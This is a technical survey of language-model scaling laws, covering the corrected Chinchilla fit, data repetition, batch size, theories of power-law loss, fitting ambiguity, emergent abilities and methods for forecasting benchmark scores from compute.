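Models of a fixed size departed from the power-law trend as training data increased. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. As with Jones's Hex networks, the power law held over a long range only when model size could increase.

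In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the prediction error of transformers, the design behind today's language models, falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute. Their results favoured very large models trained on relatively little text. GPT-3 and Gopher, two leading models of that period, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

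In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb.

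### The Chinchilla formula and its corrected coefficients

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of real text. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too small a model, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having too little data.

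In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the published coefficients did not fit the published data. They recovered the data from a chart in the original paper by converting each dot's colour into a loss, then refitted the equation to 240 points.

| Coefficient | Original fit, before rounding | Corrected fit | Standard error of corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
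| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 | 1,293.2 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model on Chinchilla's scale, but Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their two other methods supported. The corrected fit also gives about 20. The discrepancy had two causes. First, the paper rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, the fitting program mistakenly averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, so it stopped before finding the best fit. Stopping early also made the confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

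### Growing one input or both

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a parameter term of 0.0815 and a data term of 0.0752. The reducible loss is their sum, 0.157.

With ten times the compute, parameters and tokens can each increase by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of 10. The parameter term falls to 0.0546 and the data term to 0.0493, so the reducible loss falls by 34% to 0.104. The next table continues the calculation and compares it with using all the extra compute on one input.

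| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss, both grow equally | Only parameters grow | Only data grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.112 | 0.114 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.075 | 0.081 |

At ten times the compute, the three strategies differ by less than 0.01, so a short experiment could easily fail to show the difference. The differences grow with more compute. With the data fixed, even an infinitely large model still has the data term of 0.075, a level that balanced growth reaches with only about 60 times the compute.

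Balanced growth follows a power law because the two terms shrink at nearly the same rate. Lu (2026) derives this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when shifting a little compute between parameters and data would not reduce it. At that point a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b, so the two terms keep a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Both terms, and therefore their sum, then fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is compute.

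With the corrected coefficients, the exponent is 0.178, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. With the original ones, the exponent is 0.155, and halving the loss takes about 88 times the compute. Returns diminish steeply either way. In the balanced column, each unit of compute between 10 and 100 lowers the loss about a fifteenth as much as each unit between 1 and 10.

How the curve looks depends on the chart's axes and whether it includes the floor, E. In the example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers total loss from 1.974 to 1.921, a drop of under 3%, which looks like saturation on ordinary axes. Subtracting E and using logarithmic axes turns the same numbers into a straight line. Which chart matters more depends on how much a small fall in loss improves performance on real tasks, which the formula does not predict.

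The floor is also uncertain. Its standard error of 0.03 is about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible loss, and about two-thirds of the reducible loss that would remain after a thousandfold increase in compute. A forecast for that much compute therefore depends heavily on the estimate of the floor, which nobody has measured directly.

The formula also predicts higher loss when parameters and data are out of balance. A model with four times Chinchilla's parameters and a quarter of its data would have about 12% more reducible loss than Chinchilla for the same compute. Balanced training could match that higher loss with just over half the compute.

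Developers now often err deliberately in the other direction, training small models on a lot of data, because a small model is cheaper to run once trained. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) mentions models trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, about 84% of the reducible loss of a model with a billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens comes from its small size. Doubling its data again would remove only 3.5% of the reducible loss. A chart of such models could make pretraining seem to have reached a ceiling when only small models have.

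### Repeated data

Balanced growth requires a supply of new text that grows with compute. According to Kim and colleagues, pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year and the stock of web text by about 3%. To keep growth balanced, the amount of training text would have to double every year. The obvious response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Each full pass through the data is called an *epoch*.

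Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repetition is worth. They replaced the token count D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. With that value, four epochs are worth 3.7 times the unique data, 16 epochs 10.5 times, and 40 epochs 14.9 times. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 times. In practice, the first few repeats are almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion.

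In this formula, repeating data can stop helping but never makes predictions worse. Real models can overfit, memorising their training text and getting worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in their own runs but left it out of the formula because they expected better training settings to prevent it.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and compared each loss with what the Chinchilla formula predicted for the same number of fresh tokens. The gap grew more than proportionally with the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest correction adds a penalty of P·R·N/U to the Chinchilla loss, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repeats, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique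 tokens. For a model of a given size, each further epoch lowers the data term but raises the penalty, so the loss can reach a minimum and then rise.

The two formulas give opposite advice about how to spend compute when data are scarce. Muennighoff and colleagues favour smaller models and more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues favour larger models and fewer epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained the configuration that each formula recommended for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations:

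| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The newer formula also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula did. But they confirmed their advice in a run with over 400 times as much compute and 50 times as much unique text, where a smaller model beat the one the Chinchilla formula suggested. The newer advice has not been tested at that scale.

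Training methods can reduce the maximum harm from repeating data. *Weight decay* pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual amount cut the overfitting constant by about 70%.

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. Under standard settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With 300-million-parameter models, the loss would approach 3.34 as more models were added, or 3.27 with settings chosen for averaging. Averaging just three of these models gave a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

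Kim and colleagues' best recipe let both the size and the number of models grow. The standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the best recipe's estimated limit. Each limit depended on the training method as well as the 200 million tokens of data, so fitting only the first curve would have given a limit that a different method could pass. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate eight of the models, which kept 83% of the gain without the need to keep running all eight.

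### Batch size

Parameters and data affect how good a model becomes, while batch size mostly affects how long training takes. At each training step, the model processes a batch of examples, averages the adjustments calculated from them, and updates its parameters once. Larger batches require fewer sequential updates, and many chips can split the work of each batch, so training finishes sooner.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for the progress from one update:

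progress = maximum progress/(1 + K/B).

B is the batch size, and K measures how much the suggested adjustments vary between examples. The formula is a Hill function with a steepness of 1, so it has no accelerating part. When B is far below K, the average adjustment is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per update. Once B is far above K, any two random batches suggest almost the same adjustment, so doubling the batch doubles the computation per update but adds little progress. The change happens around B = K, where an update makes half the maximum progress. Researchers call this the *critical batch size*.

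A full training run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples. At a tenth of that size, it takes 11 times the minimum number of updates but only 10% more examples than the minimum, and at ten times the critical size the figures for updates and examples are swapped.

In an older experiment with the language model BERT, the developers of LAMB, a training method designed for large batches, found no further speed-up when they raised the batch size from 65,536 text sequences to 131,072, or 16.8 million tokens. The scaling law in *Power Lines* (Bergsma et al., 2025) puts the critical batch size for that run at about 12 million tokens. Below that size, batch size can have little effect on the final result. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best achievable loss changed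 by no more than 0.004 across batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens.

The critical batch size changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it directly by taking partly trained copies of two OLMo language models, continuing the training with different batch sizes and checking which sizes made the loss worse. The critical size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents. By increasing the batch size to match during training, they trained a model with 43% fewer updates and a slightly lower loss. They also found that the noise measure McCandlish and colleagues had recommended underestimated the critical size by several orders of magnitude, so the method for locating the formula's bend has held up less well than the formula's general shape.

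Across whole runs, the critical batch size grows as the amount of training data to the power of about 0.47, according to measurements used in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Ten times the data would then allow a batch about three times as large, but the number of sequential updates would still rise by a factor of about 3.4, so more chips alone cannot keep the training time constant.

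### Why the loss might follow a power law

The definition of loss does not require a power law. One explanation for why loss follows one is that a model learns many separate skills or facts, each along its own S-curve, and that it learns the common ones first. Suppose one group of skills accounts for half of the reducible loss, the next for a quarter, the next for an eighth, and so on without end. Each group is rarer than the one before and takes four times as much data to learn. Suppose also that the learned share of each group follows a Hill function with a steepness of 2, which is an S-curve on both linear and logarithmic axes.

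| Data | Group 1 learned | Group 2 learned | Group 3 learned | Reducible loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.4% | 0.02% | 97% |
| 4 | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 73% |
| 16 | 94% | 50% | 6% | 40% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 20% |
| 256 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 94% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 99.998% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 5% |

Every group saturates, but from 16 units onward the total halves with each fourfold increase in data, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. This happens because whenever one group levels off, another is falling steeply. The total is almost flat at the start, when the model has not yet learned even the easiest group, and it would become flat again if the groups ran out. Hestness and colleagues described these three regions. The exponent would match the corrected Chinchilla value for data, 0.366, if each group needed about 6.7 times as much data as the last instead of four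 times.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studied the simplest toy model that can produce power-law learning curves with any exponent. In such accounts, the exponent comes from the data, because it depends on how quickly skills become rarer. The blog post *scaling laws* describes recent support for this view from Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, whose 2026 formula predicts the data exponent from measurable statistics of the text. One is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more of the preceding text.

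A rival explanation, from Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, puts the cause in the model and divides the reducible loss into three parts. The first depends on the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers a transformer uses to represent each token. Language has far more features than the list has entries, so the features must overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. The overlapping features interfere with one another, and the resulting loss falls in proportion to 1/width. The second part comes from the model's layers, which mostly refine the same estimate instead of building on one another, so their errors average out in proportion to 1/depth. The third comes from the way models turn their internal scores into probabilities. As predictions approach the right answer, the signal for further correction fades, so this part of the loss falls only in proportion to 1/(training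 time)^(1/3).

The number of parameters is proportional to width squared times depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, the first two parts combine into a loss that falls as N^(−1/3), while the third part falls as D^(−1/3). If parameters and data also grow in proportion, the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6). Ten times the compute would then remove 32% of the reducible loss, compared with 34% under the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. Liu also fitted the three parts to about 200 of the data points that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fitted exponents were 0.98 for width, 1.2 for depth and 0.30 for data, with an average error of 0.4%.

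If rare skills set the exponent, training on different data should change it. If superposition and averaging set it, changing the architecture should affect it but changing the data should not. Liu's most optimistic estimate is that a redesigned model's reducible loss would scale as C^(−1/2), so ten times the compute would remove 68% of that loss instead of about a third.

Existing evidence does not show whether the exponent depends mainly on the data or on the model and its training. Hestness and colleagues found very different exponents in different fields but nearly the same exponent for two different language-model designs, which suggests that the data matters more. But both designs shared the final step that Liu holds responsible for slow training, and the fields used different error measures. Kim and colleagues found an exponent of 1.02 for model size in well-regularised models, about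 three times the usual value. This suggests that training settings matter too, although the estimate is based on only four model sizes.

### Bends in the curve

A power law fitted over one range can change slope in another. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for such cases in 2022, which they called a broken neural scaling law. With a single break it is

y = E + A·x^(−c)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f).

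Well below x = d, the reducible part falls with exponent c. Well above it, the exponent is c + g, and f sets how gradual the change is. If g is positive, progress speeds up after the break. If g is negative, progress slows and can reverse. Each additional break needs another factor of the same kind. The formula can describe many curves that a simple power law cannot, but it helps little in forecasting a break that has not begun, because data from well below d look the same whatever the values of d and g.

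Some bends in the scaling curve come from the training procedure. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to do worse than the trend on larger datasets, larger batches and higher learning rates usually brought them much closer to it. Steady scaling requires a training goal that the model cannot satisfy by a shortcut, data with more structure left to learn, an architecture that stays numerically stable as it grows, and settings that suit the new size. If any of these is missing, performance can appear to have reached a ceiling. But even an unbroken scaling law predicts ever smaller gains per unit of compute, so press reports in 2024 that pretraining had slowed were not in themselves evidence of a break.

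The Chinchilla formula also fails when there is very little training data. As the amount of data, D, approaches zero, the formula's data term grows without limit, but a model that has learned nothing has a finite loss. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) replaces the formula with one whose predicted loss ranges from that of an uninformed guess down to the floor. The new formula also separates unique data from repeated data and accounts for overfitting. It predicted the loss of larger runs more accurately than earlier formulas on all five published sets of language-model results that Bryant tested.

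### Errors in the fit

Even with the right formula, the way researchers count an input can change the answer. Kaplan and Hoffmann disagreed about how to divide compute between parameters and data. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes this to Kaplan's use of models that had not finished training. Pearce and Song's *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes it to Kaplan and colleagues leaving out the parameters that store the model's vocabulary and using smaller models. In Pearce and Song's experiments with tiny models, changing only how parameters were counted reproduced both results, whereas changing the training lengths and schedules did not. Their explanation has stronger support because they tested both explanations.

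Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, show why this kind of omission matters. They altered the parameter counts in the Chinchilla data and refitted the formula. Multiplying every count by the same number left the exponent a almost unchanged, because this only shifts the line on logarithmic axes. Adding the same number to every count bent the line, since 40 million extra parameters would nearly double the smallest model and hardly affect the largest. Additions and subtractions of up to that size gave values of a from 0.20 to 0.48. With b unchanged, ten times the compute would remove between 26% and 38% of the reducible loss across that range. The actual uncertainty in Chinchilla's parameter counts, up to 15%, made no meaningful difference.

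The choice among nearly equal fits matters more for long forecasts. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other coefficients that matched each set at least as well. It extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. At that distance, estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by factors of 14 to 146 between equally good fits. The standard method returns only one of these fits, and which one depends partly on where its search starts.

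A better search narrows the range of predictions but may not eliminate it. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the best possible score whose compute predictions differed by a factor of about 75. Such factors are large partly because the curve is very flat, so a small difference in predicted loss means a huge difference in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all near-best fits.

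Readers often cannot make that check themselves. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li et al.) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a power law, but most left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

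## Fitting benchmark scores against training compute

Developers care about loss mainly because models that predict text better usually also do better at useful tasks, but loss and task performance improve along different curves. Loss falls from the first training step, and its floor is far enough away that the reducible part can follow a power law over many powers of ten. A benchmark score stays at the level of guessing until the model has learned enough to answer some of the questions, and it can't exceed 100%. It therefore tends to follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute, starting flat, then rising, then flattening again as it nears its maximum.

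The difficulty of the test determines which part of the S-curve a model is on. The figures below, for three of Meta's Llama models, come from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). HellaSwag tests choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and HumanEval tests writing short programs.

| Model | Training compute (operations) | HellaSwag | MMLU | HumanEval |
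|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 12.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 87.3% | 69.8% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 88.0% | 79.2% | 52.4% |

HellaSwag scores look saturated, while gains are slowing on MMLU and speeding up on HumanEval. Meta changed the training data between the two generations, which may have helped on some tests more than others, so these trends do not reflect compute alone.

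### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sometimes the S-curve is so steep that the score seems to jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collected dozens of such cases and called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as compute grew by several powers of ten, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with 10^22 operations or fewer scored at chance level, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 scored far higher. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not have predicted these abilities.

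One of their cases shows how easily chance-level scores can be mistaken for a permanent limit. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with about 3 × 10^23 operations, scored no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which kept the same basic design but was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, later scored above chance.

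Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Let ℓ be a model's loss on each token of the correct answer. The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−ℓ). If the answer has n tokens, the test gives credit only when all of them are right, and errors are independent, then

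accuracy ≈ p^n = e^(−n·ℓ).

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the loss per token falls as a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.5, so that ten times the compute divides the loss by 3.16.

| Relative compute | Loss per token | Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
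|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 36.8% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.316 | 72.9% | 2.7 | 4.2% |
| 100 | 0.100 | 90.5% | 0.95 | 36.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 96.9% | 0.31 | 72.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 90.5% |

Per-token accuracy rises most in the first step and less in each later one. Exact-match accuracy barely rises in the first step, then climbs from 4% to 73% over the next two. The first model would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, even though it already gets over a third of the tokens right.

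Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough measure.

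The jump in exact-match accuracy still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. The dispute is about whether it was predictable. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that loss improved on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks while the scores were flat, but they considered this an incomplete explanation. The improvement in loss didn't help them predict where the jump would come, and some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

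Later work supports them in part. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text. Models with equal loss got about equal scores on 12 test sets, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, MMLU, the school mathematics test GSM8K and a Chinese counterpart of each, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. To check whether all-or-nothing marking caused this bend, the researchers also plotted the average probability of the correct option for MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, and the bend remained. Extrapolating from weaker models would not have predicted it.

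Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from compute because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) followed the probability of the correct answer through each stage of scoring, for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the science test ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. This fell to about 40% of the questions after the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the listed options, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation again. For example, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 3% gets no mark. A larger model that gives them 4% and 5% still gets no mark, although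 it gives the right answer twice the probability. A smoother score calculated from the same rescaled probabilities did not restore the lost correlation, which limits the remedy proposed in the 2023 paper.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues disagreed with both camps in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they cannot tell a change in ability from luck. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times with different random starting values and tested them on addition problems longer than any in training. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, a high one for models that had learned the general method and a low one for models that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. A chart with one run per size jumps when one run falls in the low cluster and the run at the next size falls in the high one, but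 a different set of runs can give a nearly straight line.

They found the same split in a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters. They reset the top of the model and retrained it 80 times on a mixture that included 10% MMLU questions. One cluster of retrained copies scored near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while the other scored 25% or more. When the experiment used a model three times as large, all the copies did about as well as guessing or better. The two clusters also appeared in the loss, so the scoring method could not have created them. Whether full-scale training runs vary this much is unknown, because nobody repeats them enough times to measure it.

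The way benchmarks are scored explains most of the published jumps, but some remain under every measure researchers have tried. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the later literature and comes to a similar view. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another proposed explanation, that larger models become steadily better at learning from examples in the prompt and that this predictable skill accounts for many apparently new ones.

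### Predicting scores from compute

If equal loss means equal scores, a developer can predict a score in two steps. The first uses the Chinchilla formula to get from parameters and training tokens to a loss, L, and the second uses a falling logistic curve to get from L to a score:

score = f + r/(1 + e^(k·(L − L₀))).

Here f is the score from guessing, r is the distance from there to the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint and k sets the steepness. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), by Bhagia and colleagues, takes L to be the loss on the test's correct answers. They fitted both steps to a "ladder" of small models. The ladder took about 1% of the compute of the model they wanted to predict, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026).

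The second step is well supported when the training data stay the same. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models with 14 to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve of score against loss for each task, whether their training repeated the same text or used paraphrases of it. The method's weakness is that errors in the first step carry over into the second. If f is 25%, r is 75 points and k is 10, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss shifts the predicted score by almost 4 points near the midpoint, but hardly at all near the floor or the ceiling.

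The direct method skips the loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where C is training compute and Q is the score as a fraction. For multiple-choice tests they first remove the effect of guessing by replacing Q with (Q − chance)/(1 − chance), so that on a four-option test 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5.

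If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves ln Q, which is the same as taking the square root of the score. Starting from 1%, successive tenfold increases in compute give scores of 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%, which form an S-curve on a logarithmic compute axis. On a linear axis, the curve accelerates only while the score is below e^(−(1 + 1/α)), or about 1.3% when α is 0.3, so almost all of the apparent take-off comes from the logarithmic scale.

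The exact-match column in the ten-token example follows this law, because −ln of the accuracy is ten times the loss per token, and the loss per token is a power law in compute. This is one way the law could arise, at least for tests that require exact answers. Krajewski and colleagues present the law as an observed regularity and do not settle what causes it.

They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens in 130 experiments, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the law to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on the science test SciQ to 5.6 on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of methods, the average error was 1.5 points for the direct law and between 4 and 5 for two versions of the two-step method. A more flexible direct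 formula, the broken scaling law with one bend, fitted the smaller runs more closely but predicted the larger ones slightly worse on average. It was still the more accurate predictor on six of the twelve benchmarks.

The fits excluded scores less than five points above chance. All the models in the main comparison were trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics. With a dataset of ordinary web pages instead, the law still fitted eight general tests, but performance on code and mathematics fell to chance.

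Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, added a second input, the length of the prompt, which they varied by including up to 511 worked examples. Their formula is a product:

score = [1 − e^(−A·C^α)] × [1 − e^(−B·n^β)] × penalty,

where C is training compute, n is the prompt length in tokens and the penalty cuts the score towards zero when the prompt exceeds the length the model can handle. (The original has two further constants that only change the units.) Multiplying the terms means that extra examples help only as far as the model can use them. They fitted it to 12 versions of Llama-2 on 65,500 test items and got average errors of 1.0 points in arithmetic, 3.7 in common-sense reasoning and 0.7 in translation.

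Those small errors are weak evidence about returns to compute. The 12 versions come from two base models, so they cover only two amounts of compute, one about twice the other. A curve with two adjustable constants can pass through any two rising points. A better test was to predict the scores of five other models, trained with 2.4 × 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 operations. The errors averaged about 4 points in arithmetic and translation and 9 in common-sense reasoning, where Google's Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points above its prediction. The fitted values of α, from 0.23 to 0.40, imply diminishing returns per unit of compute from the start.

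Someone planning a budget may care more about what a good developer can achieve than about the average. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Most of the models had received further training after pretraining, such as practice at following instructions. For each benchmark they fitted

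attainable score = y₀ + r·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C),

where C is the compute used in pretraining alone and σ is the logistic curve. They chose the constants so that about 98% of models would score below the curve.

They then checked each curve against models from the following period. The share of new models scoring below the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute and 2.4 for a more flexible curve. These errors are for the share of models, and an individual score can be much further off. The check covered only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so it showed that the curves held over time but did not test whether they extend to larger models.

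At 10^24 operations, the fitted curves give an attainable score of 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Four of the six curves were stable over time, but the one for mathematics kept rising. Taking release dates into account, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, the attainable score rose from 15% to 52%. A mathematics curve fitted in the early period would therefore have underestimated what later models of the same size could score.

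### Tasks without a predictable trend

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre et al., 2024). Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, reversed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

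To get the 39% figure, Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss, so they classed a task with a steep but clean S-curve as a breakthrough. They also plotted scores against loss instead of compute, so the figure leaves out any error in predicting the loss.

Some of the irregularity came from the experimental setup. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in both Gadre's study and another one. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's study but followed a clean trend in the other, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the other study because the models there covered too narrow a range of loss. On the conversational test CoQA, measuring loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training datasets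 seemed better.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports forecasting errors across 66 tasks, including some where performance plateaued or got worse with scale. Predictions from logistic scaling laws were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, compared with 1.99 for a neural network trained to extrapolate from earlier scores and token-level losses. A method with a low average error can still forecast a particular task badly, so a developer needs to check each task separately before relying on its curve.

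### How questions of different difficulty average out

A benchmark score is an average over questions, and its curve can have a different shape from the curve for any single question. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that gives each question its own difficulty and logistic curve. Suppose a benchmark has five equal groups of questions, and each group needs ten times as much compute as the one before to reach 50% accuracy. Within each group, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by ten.

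| Relative compute | Easiest group | Middle group | Hardest group | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 30.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 9.1% | 69.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 88.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.999% | 99.9% | 90.9% | 98.0% |

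Most of the middle group's rise, from 9% to 91%, happens in two steps. The average rises by 18 to 20 points at each of four consecutive steps, which is almost a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Similarly, in the explanation of the power law for loss, ever rarer skills added up to a smooth total. Here the average follows a nearly straight line only while there are harder questions left to learn.

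Uneven question difficulty creates false slowdowns in the average score. Without the middle group, the average would gain 21 points between 10 and 100 units of compute, then 14.5 in each of the next two steps, then 21 again. The models would improve on each remaining question just as before, but too few questions would be near their level in the middle of the range. Someone with only the first half of the data could mistake the smaller gains for the start of a plateau.

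### Floors, ceilings and Humanity's Last Exam

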